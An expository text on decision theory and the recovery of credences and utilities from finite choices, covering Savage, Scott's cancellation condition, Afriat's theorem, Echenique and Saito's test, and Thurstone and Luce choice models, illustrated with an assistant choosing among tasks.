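Jeffrey and Bolker's endlessly divisible propositions form an atomless algebra. An algebra is a collection of propositions that also contains their negations and combinations, and an atom is a proposition that nothing more specific can divide. Without atoms, "the assistant gets task A" divides into getting A in the morning and getting it later, and each of these divides again, so no proposition describes a possible world completely. Repeated division into equally good and equally likely halves provides fine units of credence, as coin tosses do for Savage. Division also provides the third proposition that the impartiality axiom needs for comparing two equally good ones. By contrast, the three tasks in the earlier example about news gave only six pieces of news worth ranking.

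### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's demand for constant acts has drawn more criticism than his infinite set of states. Fishburn, Patrick Maher and James Joyce have all objected to this demand, and Joyce (1999) counts it among the main problems with Savage's theorem.

In the example of the cook with the sixth egg, most functions from states to outcomes describe impossible acts. The cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, these acts lead, in order, to a six-egg omelette, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, or a five-egg omelette and a wasted good egg. If it is rotten, they lead to no omelette and five wasted eggs, a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, or a five-egg omelette. Six outcomes and two states make 36 functions, but only nine of them put each outcome in a state where it can occur. None of the nine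 is a constant act, which gives the same outcome in both states. For example, one constant act would produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg were rotten.

Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who chooses to fly and finds the flight cancelled. The traveller can't arrive by plane at noon if there is no flight, yet Savage's theory requires an act that brings about this outcome, or an equally valuable one, even when the flight is cancelled. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes an agent who must rank an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require acts like these.

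One reply is that the agent doesn't need to have these acts available. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, points out that Savage can't have meant to require this. An agent that could perform every constant act would choose the one that guarantees the best outcome, and would have no use for a theory of decision under uncertainty. People have preferences about many things they cannot do, and the theorem may use those preferences too.

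This answers the complaint that the acts are unavailable, but some of them are impossible. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine a miraculous omelette, but they object that he must also take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary breakfasts and give it a utility. The reply also creates a problem for an experimenter. She can let the assistant carry out an act that exists, but for an impossible one she has to rely on a stated choice, which is only a report of a preference.

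Elliott's other reply is that the problem depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If the cook cares only about whether he has breakfast, there are two outcomes, and he can probably secure either whatever the state of the egg. If he values every possible world differently, no act could guarantee an outcome exactly as good as one particular world. The assistant that chooses among three tasks is closer to the first case. The experimenter can hand it task A in any weather, so her constant acts are real as long as the weather doesn't affect how much the assistant values the task.

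Elliott concedes that most people care about far more than two or three things. Coarse descriptions also lose the distinctions that made sense of Erna's choices from the fruit basket. Each such distinction adds outcomes that can occur only in some circumstances, and so adds impossible acts. Elliott considers the richness assumptions a real difficulty for Savage, but not the deepest obstacle to inferring beliefs and desires from choices.

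### Theorems that ask for less

Gaifman and Liu showed that Savage's theorem can do without most of the constant acts. They keep two, one better than the other, and give their outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. Bets with these two prizes are enough to derive every credence. Any other outcome only has to be feasible, meaning that some act yields it in an event the agent does not rule out.

Suppose the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.8, and an act gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and the outcome with utility 0 if it is rotten. The experimenter looks for a bet that he finds equally attractive. The bet gives him the outcome with utility 1 on some part of the event that the egg is good, and the outcome with utility 0 otherwise. If that part has a probability of 0.6, then 0.8 × u(omelette) = 0.6, so the omelette has a utility of 0.75, and the cook never had to imagine it made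 with a rotten egg. The method gives utilities for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu think is enough for any realistic decision.

Their harder result removes the need to combine infinitely many events. Savage eliminated one leftover at a time, whereas they divide the states into many parts at once and shrink all the leftovers together until they are too small to matter. The set of states must still be infinite, but it can now be countable, like the whole numbers. They also show how to build such a set from a finite one by repeatedly splitting each state. In some of the resulting models, no event has a probability of exactly one half, although some events have probabilities as close to one half as anyone likes.

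*The Likelihood Method for Decision Under Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui and Wakker 2005) replaces P6 with solvability for events. Suppose an act is worse than g, but becomes better than g if we improve its outcome throughout some event. Solvability then requires that making the same improvement on only some part of that event would make the act exactly as good as g. The paper also adds an Archimedean axiom, which rules out an infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that the agent takes seriously. Every agent with ordinary credences satisfies this axiom, since the probabilities of those events would otherwise add up to more than 1.

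Their 2020 paper shows how to measure belief using solvability. The experimenter picks an unlikely event and uses solvability to split off others that are equally likely, until what remains is less likely than the first event. Suppose she ends up with 19 equally likely events, including the first, and a remainder. If the assistant considers rain more likely than 12 of these events together but less likely than 13, its credence in rain is between 12/20 and 13/19, or about 0.60 and 0.68. Starting with a less likely event gives a narrower range.

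The 2005 theorem also drops the requirement that the agent consider every combination of events. Savage's agent needs a credence for each combination of train delay and bus delay, even if every bet on offer concerns only the train or only the bus. Abdellaoui and Wakker allow the agent to be offered bets on each without being offered any bets on both together.

Solvability can even hold with finitely many states, but only if they are equally likely. For example, the states could be the faces of a fair die, and the tasks could have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose one act gives the worst task on every face, so its utilities sum to 0, and another act, g, has a sum of 3. Replacing the worst task with the middle one on all six faces would raise the first act's sum to 6, which is too high, but replacing it on three faces gives exactly 3. If the tasks are worth 0, 1 and 3 instead, solvability fails.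 Each replacement of the middle task with the best one then adds 2 to the sum, so these replacements can't make an act with a sum of 6 equal to one with a sum of 7.

Other economists, including Faruk Gul, have proved theorems for finite sets of states that need not be equally likely. These theorems require a rich set of outcomes instead, such as every possible sum of money.

### Five states and no probabilities

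It might seem that richness only adds precision, so that an agent with consistent preferences over a few bets would at least have some credences that fit them. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed four conditions for ranking events by likelihood:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one.
- The certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
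- If two events are each joined with a third that overlaps neither, their order stays the same.

Savage's consistency axioms ensure that an agent's bets satisfy all four conditions. If there are at most four states, every ranking that satisfies these conditions fits some probability function. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking with five states that satisfies the conditions but fits no probability function.

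Suppose exactly one of five runners will win a race, and write {1,3} for the event that runner 1 or runner 3 wins. By its choices among bets, the assistant reveals four judgements:

- {4} is more likely than {1,3}.
- {2,3} is more likely than {1,4}.
- {1,5} is more likely than {3,4}.
- {1,3,4} is more likely than {2,5}.

If probabilities fitted these judgements, the four events on the left would have a greater total probability than the four on the right. But runners 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on both sides, and runners 2 and 5 each appear once. Both totals are therefore 2P(1) + P(2) + 2P(3) + 2P(4) + P(5), so no probabilities fit all four judgements. Some probabilities may still fit any three of them. For example, probabilities proportional to 2, 6, 7, 10 and 16 for the five runners fit the first three judgements but not the fourth, because {2,5} totals 22 and {1,3,4} totals 19.

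The assistant can nevertheless rank all 32 events without breaking any of de Finetti's conditions. From least to most likely, and starting with the impossible event, the lower half of one such ranking is

∅, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {4}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {5}, {1,2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {1,5}, {1,2,4}, {2,5}.

The upper half consists of the complements of these events in reverse order, beginning with {1,3,4}.

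One argument against such an assistant is that it can end up paying for nothing. Suppose each bet pays $10, and the assistant holds the four bets on the right-hand events. It would pay a little to exchange each for the corresponding bet on the left. After four exchanges it has paid four times, but it holds as many winning bets as before, whoever wins the race. Like the money pump, this argument assumes that the assistant will pay for each exchange regardless of what else it holds.

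P6 would have exposed the problem, because any ranking that satisfies both P6 and de Finetti's conditions fits a probability function. The assistant could not have extended its ranking to a sufficiently fine set of events, such as long series of coin tosses, without breaking one of the conditions. Richness axioms thus help rule out inconsistencies that consistency axioms alone may not reveal when there are few options.

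### Scott's condition

In 1964 the American logician Dana Scott found a condition that works for any finite set of states. It applies to two lists of n events, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, where each state appears as many times in one list as in the other. The same event may appear more than once in a list. If Aᵢ is at least as likely as Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ must be at least as likely as Aₙ. This condition is called cancellation because the states in the two lists cancel out. In the race, the first three judgements require {2,5} to be at least as likely as {1,3,4}, but the assistant judges the opposite.

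Cancellation implies transitivity, through the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, and de Finetti's condition about joining a third event, through two lists of length two. Longer lists give further conditions. Scott proved that if a complete ranking satisfies cancellation and de Finetti's second and third conditions, some probability function fits it. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. Either the inequalities have a solution, or some of them, repeated a whole number of times, add up to a contradiction. The events in those inequalities then form lists that violate cancellation.

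The condition has no maximum list length, so it stands for an infinite series of axioms. Abdellaoui and Wakker mention this complexity as a reason to prefer theorems with richness axioms. For a finite set of comparisons, though, a computer can look for a solution to the inequalities.

Scott's condition guarantees that suitable probabilities exist, but usually many sets of them fit. With three runners, credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rank all eight events in the same order as credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ties sometimes leave only one set that fits. For example, an assistant that is indifferent between betting on each of the three runners must have a credence of 1/3 in each.

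### Equally spaced outcomes

Davidson and Suppes wanted a theorem that needed only finitely many options and still gave unique numbers. They objected that nobody could fully test Ramsey's or Savage's theory, because both require infinitely many choices. Physicists also use infinite sets, but their measurements are accurate enough to justify the idealisation, whereas in 1956 it was still an open question whether anyone could measure preferences at all.

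Davidson and Suppes followed Ramsey's order, starting with an event of probability one half, but they assumed a finite set of outcomes equally spaced in utility. They also compared bets only with other bets, never with a sure outcome. Somebody who enjoys gambling may take a bet for the thrill, but if the thrill is the same for every bet, it cancels out when two bets are compared.

With five tasks, numbered from best to worst, the axioms imply three ties between bets on the half-believed event:

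u₁ + u₄ = u₂ + u₃

u₂ + u₅ = u₃ + u₄

u₁ + u₅ = u₂ + u₄

The first equation makes the step from task 1 to task 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4. The second makes the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 4 to 5, and the third makes the first and last steps equal. All four steps are therefore equal, and utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit. Four tasks would yield only the first equation, which leaves the middle step undetermined, so the uniqueness result needs at least five outcomes.

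We can calculate the assistant's credences from its indifference between other bets. Suppose the tasks are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the assistant is indifferent between two bets. The first gives the task worth 3 if it rains and the task worth 0 if it doesn't. The second gives the task worth 2 if it rains and the task worth 3 if it doesn't. Choosing the first bet over the second gains 1 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, so the assistant's credence in rain is 0.75.

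The drawback is that only some credences are possible. With N outcomes, every credence must have the form m/(m + n), where m and n are whole numbers below N. For example, five tasks allow credences of 1/4 and 2/5 in two events that cannot both happen, but they don't allow the sum, 13/20, as the credence that one or the other will happen. The general addition law of probability therefore fails, although the credences in an event and its opposite still add up to 1, and an event never gets a lower credence than one it includes.

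An experimenter also has to find outcomes that are equally spaced. Sums of money make this easier, because she can adjust them. *Decision Making* (1957) reports an experiment in which Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel had students choose between bets for small amounts of money. To create an event with a subjective probability of one half, they used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. Students might have favoured heads over tails if they had used a coin, but were unlikely to favour one nonsense syllable over another.

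The experimenters could not observe indifference directly, so they varied the amounts and looked for the point where a student's choice switched. This gave a range for each equally spaced amount rather than an exact value. Davidson and Suppes acknowledged that their axioms described exact indifference, not this method of approximation, and they suspected that no finite list of axioms could describe the method.

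## How much can be recovered from only a few options?

Davidson, Suppes and Siegel could place each equally spaced sum of money only within a range, which is the usual result when an agent chooses among few options. Each choice gives an inequality, and many combinations of credence and utility may satisfy all the inequalities. Economists call a quantity identified if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it, and partially identified if they confine it to a range.

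In the earlier bet on rain, let p be the assistant's credence in rain and b the utility of writing a poem (task B), with utilities of 1 for proving a lemma (A) and 0 for sorting a list (C). The assistant chooses (A if E, C if not) over B, so p ≥ b. The inequality is not strict because the assistant may have been indifferent. The experimenter then swaps the prizes, offering (C if E, A if not), and this time the assistant chooses B, so b ≥ 1 − p. Together, the two inequalities give p ≥ 1 − p, so p is at least 0.5.

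She has learned that the assistant thinks rain is at least 50% likely, even though she doesn't know how much it likes writing poems. The two choices narrow the square of all possible pairs of p and b to a triangle with a quarter of the area. Any value of b from 0 to 1 is still possible, but values near 0 or 1 are possible only if the assistant is nearly certain of rain.

If no point in the square satisfied all the inequalities, the assistant could not be maximising expected utility with a fixed credence and fixed utilities. We assume for now that the assistant never makes a mistake, so a single contradiction is enough to rule this out. Scott's condition is the corresponding test for comparisons of likelihood.

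### Three tasks and six intervals

With task D and bets on the half-believed proposition N, the experimenter could measure credences much more finely. Suppose now that D is unavailable, but she knows that u(B) = 0.5 because the assistant is indifferent between B and the gamble (A if N, C if not). If each gamble may depend on rain or on N, but not on both, she can offer three tasks for certain, six gambles on rain and six on N. These 15 options form 105 pairs.

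One of these pairs tests whether p is above 3/4. The bet (A if E, C if not) has an expected utility of p, and the bet (A if N, B if not) has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The assistant prefers the first bet if p is above 3/4 and the second if p is below it.

Another pair consists of two bets on rain, (A if E, C if not) and (B if E, A if not). The first has an expected utility of p, and the second has 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p. These are equal when p = 2/3, so the choice tests whether p is above 2/3.

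Exchanging rain and no rain in these bets gives thresholds of 1/4 and 1/3, and comparing (A if E, C if not) with B gives 1/2. No other thresholds are possible. Tasks offered for certain are worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and gambles on N are worth 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so comparing either with bets on rain can only give thresholds that are multiples of 1/4. When the assistant compares two bets on rain, it weighs a gain of 0.5 or 1 in one kind of weather against a loss of 0.5 or 1 in the other, so the threshold can only be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

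The five thresholds divide the possible credences into six intervals: 0 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/3, 1/3 to 1/2, 1/2 to 2/3, 2/3 to 3/4, and 3/4 to 1. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 makes the same 105 choices as one with a credence of 0.68 or 0.74. The experimenter can find the interval by testing 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 in turn, and can then use the other 102 questions only to check whether the assistant is consistent. She could recognize a credence of exactly 3/4 only if she had some way to detect ties.

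Restoring D, which has a utility of 0.75, would raise the number of thresholds from five to 17. But none of the new thresholds lies between 2/3 and 3/4, so she would learn nothing more about the assistant whose credence is 0.7.

The example also makes the task easier by assuming that B is worth exactly 0.5. If the assistant preferred B to (A if N, C if not), the experimenter would know only that u(B) is above 0.5. The threshold of 2/3 would become 1/(2 − u(B)), which could lie anywhere between 2/3 and 1. If the assistant then chose (A if E, C if not) over (B if E, A if not), she could conclude that p is above 2/3. The opposite choice would give her no upper limit on p below 1.

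### How often random choices look consistent

With few options, even an agent without preferences is likely to look consistent. Suppose the assistant flips a coin to choose between each pair of three tasks, A, B and C. Of the eight possible patterns of choice, two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). The other six are transitive, so the assistant passes a test of transitivity 75% of the time.

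n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair doubles the number of possible patterns of choices, but only n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) of them match a strict ranking.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance that random choices are transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
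| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Suppose an observer initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to have a strict ranking or to flip coins. If its choices among three tasks are transitive, she should still give the coin a probability of 43%, because coin flips would produce transitive choices 75% of the time and 0.75 / 1.75 is about 0.43. With ten tasks, the same result would practically rule out the coin. Gerasimou compared choices from his menus of gift cards with those of 10,000 simulated random choosers to check whether chance could explain them.

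Instead of flipping a coin, an agent without a stable ranking might compare two lotteries by imagining one draw from each and choosing the lottery with the better result. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that choices made this way among three alternatives are fairly likely to be transitive. A small number of cycles is therefore weak evidence that someone has transitive preferences and occasionally makes mistakes.

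Some axioms can't fail a test that offers only a few options. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that continuity has no content for a finite collection of options. The lottery that would satisfy the axiom may be one that the experimenter never offered.

### Afriat's theorem

A purchase can reveal more than a choice from a pair, because a buyer turns down everything else she could have afforded. Suppose the experimenter gives the assistant 12 credits a day to spend on hours of proving lemmas and writing poems. On Monday an hour of proofs costs 1 credit and an hour of poetry costs 2, and the assistant buys 2 hours of proofs and 5 of poetry. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 5 hours of proofs and 2 of poetry.

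Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 9 credits on Monday, so the assistant could have bought it and had 3 credits left to buy more of both. The same is true of Monday's bundle on Tuesday. If the assistant always wants more hours, its choice on Monday implies that it prefers Monday's bundle, and its choice on Tuesday implies the opposite.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this test to chains. A buyer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if she buys x when y costs no more, and a strict preference if y costs less. The axiom requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, she never reveals a strict preference for y over x. Afriat's theorem, as Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, presents it, makes four statements about any finite list of purchases equivalent:

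- The purchases maximise some utility function for which every bundle has a better one nearby.
- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- For each purchase t, there is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every other purchase s, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the same prices).
- The purchases maximise some utility function that always rises with more of any good and is concave, meaning that extra amounts never add utility at an increasing rate.

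The condition about better bundles nearby excludes an agent that is indifferent among all bundles, since such an agent could buy anything. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λₜ is the value of an extra credit at that time. In the example above, the bundle bought on the other day would have cost 3 credits less on each day. The inequalities therefore require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

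Now suppose the assistant bought 8 hours of proofs and 2 of poetry on Monday, and 2 of proofs and 8 of poetry on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost 18 credits on the other day, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 6λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 6λ₂. We can satisfy both inequalities whether we rank the first bundle higher, the second higher, or the two equally. The purchases pass Afriat's test, but we can't tell from them which bundle the assistant prefers.

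They also had little chance of failing. A third of the ways to spend all 12 credits on Monday were affordable on Tuesday, and a third of Tuesday's were affordable on Monday. An assistant that picked a random point on each budget line would contradict itself only if both picks fell in these thirds, which has a probability of 1/9.

The first and last of Afriat's statements are equivalent, so if any reasonable utility function fits a finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets, a concave one fits too. Such a list therefore cannot show that a buyer's utility function is not concave.

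In 1973, Afriat proposed an index of how badly an agent violates the axiom. It measures how far we must shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. In the contradictory example, each rejected bundle cost 9 of the 12 credits, so the index is 0.75. Andrews warns that the index can equal 1 even when the agent violates the axiom, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one.

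### Credences from purchases

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, derived a test that separates beliefs from desires, which Afriat's theorem does not do. The test uses purchases of money that is paid only in certain states. Suppose the assistant can buy rain dollars, which pay only if it rains, and dry dollars, which pay only if it doesn't. It can keep the money, and we assume its utility for money is increasing and concave.

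If it buys some of both, it divides its budget so that the last credit spent on each adds equally to expected utility. Writing u′ for marginal utility, the utility gained per extra dollar, and q for prices, this condition is

p × u′(rain dollars) / q(rain) = (1 − p) × u′(dry dollars) / q(dry)

A single purchase can put a limit on the credence p. If rain dollars cost twice as much as dry ones and the assistant still buys more rain dollars than dry ones, its marginal utility of money is no higher in rain than in dry weather. It must then think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, so p is at least 2/3. The experimenter needs no further information about its utility for money.

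Echenique and Saito give an example of two purchases that no such credence and utility function fit:

| Purchase | Price of a rain dollar | Price of a dry dollar | Rain dollars bought | Dry dollars bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

In the first purchase, the assistant has $2 whether it rains or stays dry, so its marginal utility is the same in both cases (assuming a smooth utility function). Since it was willing to pay twice as much for a dollar in dry weather, it must think dry weather is twice as likely as rain. In the second purchase, the prices are equal, but it puts everything on rain. That would make sense only if an extra dollar were worth at least twice as much to the assistant when it has $8 as when it has nothing, which contradicts concavity.

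These purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. The second bundle would have cost 8 at the first prices, and the assistant spent only 6, so its first choice doesn't show that it prefers the first bundle to the second. Some utility function over bundles therefore fits both purchases, even though subjective expected utility with a concave utility function does not.

The general test uses pairs of amounts from the data, with the larger amount first in each pair. Each state and each purchase must appear as often in first place as in second. Each pair gives a ratio, the price of the first amount divided by the price of the second, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. This balance makes the unknown credences cancel, along with the unknown value of an extra credit at each purchase. In the example, we pair 8 rain dollars with 2 rain dollars, and 2 dry dollars with 0 dry dollars. The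 product is (1/1) × (2/1) = 2, which is too high.

Purchases satisfy this condition for every balanced set of pairs if and only if some credences and some concave utility function fit them. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a computer can check the whole condition efficiently by linear programming.

The test can reject an agent that maximises expected utility but enjoys risk, because it assumes that utility is concave. Echenique describes a later method that drops this assumption and searches for a utility function defined only on zero and the amounts the agent bought. The calculation becomes much harder for some theories of uncertainty.

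*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) tested people in this way and found that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function. Subjects responded to prices in the direction subjective expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to satisfy the theory. The results were essentially the same for students in a laboratory and for a general sample of Americans.

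Maxmin expected utility explained nothing more than expected utility did. In the maxmin theory, an agent considers several sets of credences and judges each option by the set that gives that option the lowest expected utility. An experiment with only two states and two purchases could not have distinguished the two theories, because Echenique and Saito prove that they fit exactly the same data in that case.

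Andrews proposes applying Afriat's test and Echenique and Saito's test to language models, since they can answer many artificial budget problems cheaply. A model that passes meets every requirement the theory places on those answers, though its credences and utilities could still be terrible. Andrews found no study that had used such purchases to test whether language models maximize subjective expected utility.

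### What happens as choices accumulate

An experimenter who wants to narrow the remaining range has to keep asking new questions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine one who offers pair after pair and, after each answer, picks any preference relation that fits all the answers so far. They prove that her estimates converge on the agent's true preferences, whichever fitting relations she picks, under three conditions:

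- The set of options has a suitable mathematical structure, as bundles of goods and lotteries over fixed prizes do.
- She considers only a closed class of locally strict preferences, and the true preferences belong to it.
- The options she uses eventually come as close as we like to every possible option, and she asks about every pair of them.

Convergence implies that if the agent strictly prefers x to y, her estimates will eventually rank x above y and continue to do so.

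Preferences are locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This excludes total indifference, which would fit any choices. A class of preferences is closed if it contains the limit of any sequence of its members.

To see why the class must be closed, suppose that the options are sums of money between $0 and $1 and the assistant prefers more money. Over time, the experimenter offers every kind of sum except $0. At any point there is a smallest sum that she has offered, perhaps 1 cent. A utility function that falls from 1 at $0 to 0 at 1 cent, and then rises steadily to 1 at $1, fits every choice so far. If she later offers smaller sums, she can move the low point closer to $0 and still fit the data. Each estimate is locally strict, but their limit is not, because in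 it $0 ties with every other sum. The class is therefore not closed.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, uses a similar example to show a gap between finite and infinite data. If preferences are continuous, an infinite list of choices among sums strictly between $0 and $1 would establish that $1 is at least as good as $0, but no finite part of the list rules out the opposite ranking.

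The experimenter can obtain a closed class by assuming that the agent always prefers more money and has preferences that satisfy a mild form of transitivity. For lotteries over fixed prizes, she can instead assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent among all the prizes. She does not need to know in advance which prize the agent likes best.

Repeating the same few menus does not satisfy the third condition. With three tasks and no gambles, there are only three pairs to ask about. Unless choices are noisy and their frequencies carry information, asking again gives the same answers, which show the order of the tasks but not how much more one is preferred than another.

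The theorem does not apply to three isolated tasks, because no preference among them is locally strict. The only option close to task A is A itself, which is not strictly better than itself. The theorem does apply if the experimenter can offer lotteries over the tasks at every probability, because the three outcomes then give infinitely many options. She could even use only lotteries that give each task a chance between 30% and 40%, since expected utility would let her extend what she learned from them to all other lotteries over the tasks.

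### From preferences to utilities and credences

Estimates can converge on the right preferences without converging on the right utilities. Suppose the experimenter already knows how the assistant ranks every gamble, and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three tasks represent this ranking. After each question k, she divides these utilities by k, adds 1 and reports the results. After question 100, for example, she reports 1.01, 1.005 and 1. Every report represents the assistant's preferences correctly, but the reported utilities all converge on 1, which would represent an assistant that is indifferent between all gambles.

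In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) use a similar example to show that a unique representation is not enough to recover utility from finite data. In their version, the problem remains even when the overall size of the utilities is held constant.

Their solution concerns acts that pay lotteries over sums of money. They assume that the agent never prefers less money to more, and they set the utility of the smallest sum at 0 and that of the largest at 1. If the agent maximises subjective expected utility and the estimated preferences converge on the true ones, then the estimated credences and utilities also converge on the true ones. The result also covers maxmin expected utility and several related theories. The solution uses money because the experimenter knows in advance which outcomes are improvements. She doesn't know this about tasks, since another assistant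 might prefer sorting lists to proving lemmas.

### Exact answers from finitely many choices

An experimenter who knows the direction of improvement can also draw exact conclusions before reaching any limit. Suppose she knows that the assistant always prefers more hours, but she has never offered it 4 hours each of proofs and poetry against 6 hours of proofs and 1 of poetry. If it chooses 3.9 hours of each over 6.1 hours of proofs and 1.1 of poetry, she can be certain that it would also prefer 4 hours of each to 6 of proofs and 1 of poetry. The bundle it chose is slightly worse than 4 hours of each, and the bundle it rejected is slightly better than 6 and 1.

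*Exact inference from finite market data* (Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2021) shows that an experimenter who asks about ever more closely spaced pairs will eventually ask a question whose answer reveals any given strict preference between bundles containing some of every good. This requires only that preferences are continuous and that more is always better.

They prove a similar result for purchases, if the prices eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible combination and preferences are strictly convex and Lipschitzian. Strictly convex means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. Lipschitzian roughly means that two neighbouring indifference curves cannot be vastly further apart in one place than in another. For any two bundles that are not equally good, finitely many purchases then reveal which one the buyer prefers. Finitely many purchases are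 also enough to predict, to any chosen precision, what she will buy at new prices.

The proof requires preferences to be Lipschitzian, which no finite set of purchases can test. The number of purchases needed also depends on which two bundles are compared, and after any fixed number, the buyer's preference is still unknown for some pairs.

Malhotra and colleagues extend the result to an observer who sees no individual purchases, only what each person in an economy owned before trading and the prices at which supply equalled demand. If different preferences always lead to different total demand at some prices and incomes, enough of these observations reveal any individual's strict preference between two bundles. One known set of conditions that guarantees this difference in demand requires at least three goods and requires demand for each to respond to income in a suitably varied way.

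## What do repeated choices and larger menus add?

Most agents do not always give the same answer when an experimenter repeats a question. Suppose she offers the assistant tasks A and B 100 times, and it proves the lemma (A) 73 times and writes the poem (B) 27 times. If an agent confuses two options more often the closer they are in utility, the 73% frequency shows how strongly the assistant prefers A, which a single choice could not show.

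A random utility model makes this assumption precise. On each occasion, the assistant adds random noise to the fixed utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The noise may represent lapses of attention or passing moods, or differences between people when many people choose once each.

### Formulas for noisy choice

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced such a model for pairs in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He gave the noise a normal distribution. If the noise in each option is independent and has standard deviation σ, then

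P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal frequencies do not imply equal distances unless the noise is also equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, each with 1.5 times as much noise as the one before. People prefer the second to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second 71% of the time, but the gap between the second and third is 1.5 times as large.

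In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found in 1929. Each option has a positive worth w, and

P(x over y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y))

The psychologist Duncan Luce extended this to menus of any size in 1959. Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing x is w(x) divided by the total worth of everything on the menu. If we write each worth as e^u(x), so that utility is the logarithm of worth, we get the logit rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on choices among separate options assumes this rule.

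Suppose the assistant chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 in both cases, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so we can assign A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Their worths are then about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Bradley and Terry's formula predicts that A beats C with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If the experimenter offers all three tasks together, Luce's rule predicts shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

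Thurstone's formula with equal noise predicts that A is chosen over C 89% of the time. An experimenter would need thousands of repetitions to tell this from 88%, so the choice between the two formulas rarely matters for pairs.

### Where the logit rule comes from

Luce's rule follows from a random utility model if the noise in each option is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, meaning that it falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) motivates this distribution as one that describes the largest of many random values.

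Suppose that on some occasion the total utility of task A, including noise, is t. The assistant chooses A if the totals for B and C are both below t, which has probability

exp(−e^(u(B) − t)) × exp(−e^(u(C) − t))

The probability density of A's total at t is e^(u(A) − t) × exp(−e^(u(A) − t)). Multiplying the two expressions gives

e^(u(A) − t) × exp(−S × e^(−t)), where S = e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C)

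We now integrate over all values of t. Substituting z for e^(−t) turns the integral into e^u(A) times the integral of e^(−Sz) from zero to infinity. That remaining integral equals 1/S, so the probability of choosing A is e^u(A) / S, which is Luce's rule.

John Yellott proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) that noise distributions other than Gumbel also lead to Bradley and Terry's formula for pairs, but that only Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule for menus of three. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for every pair of tasks but different predictions about what the assistant will choose from all three.

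### What the frequencies can test

With two options, the Bradley-Terry model can fit any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 100% with some difference in utility, so the experimenter cannot test the model. With three, the model implies that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If the assistant in the example chose A over C 60% of the time, no utilities would fit its choices.

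In general, n options give n(n − 1)/2 frequencies, and the model has n − 1 free parameters because one utility can be set to zero. Ten options give 45 frequencies for nine parameters. Thurstone's model has 2n − 2 parameters if each option has its own amount of noise, so the frequencies outnumber the parameters only when there are at least five options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) fitted this version to a language model's choices.

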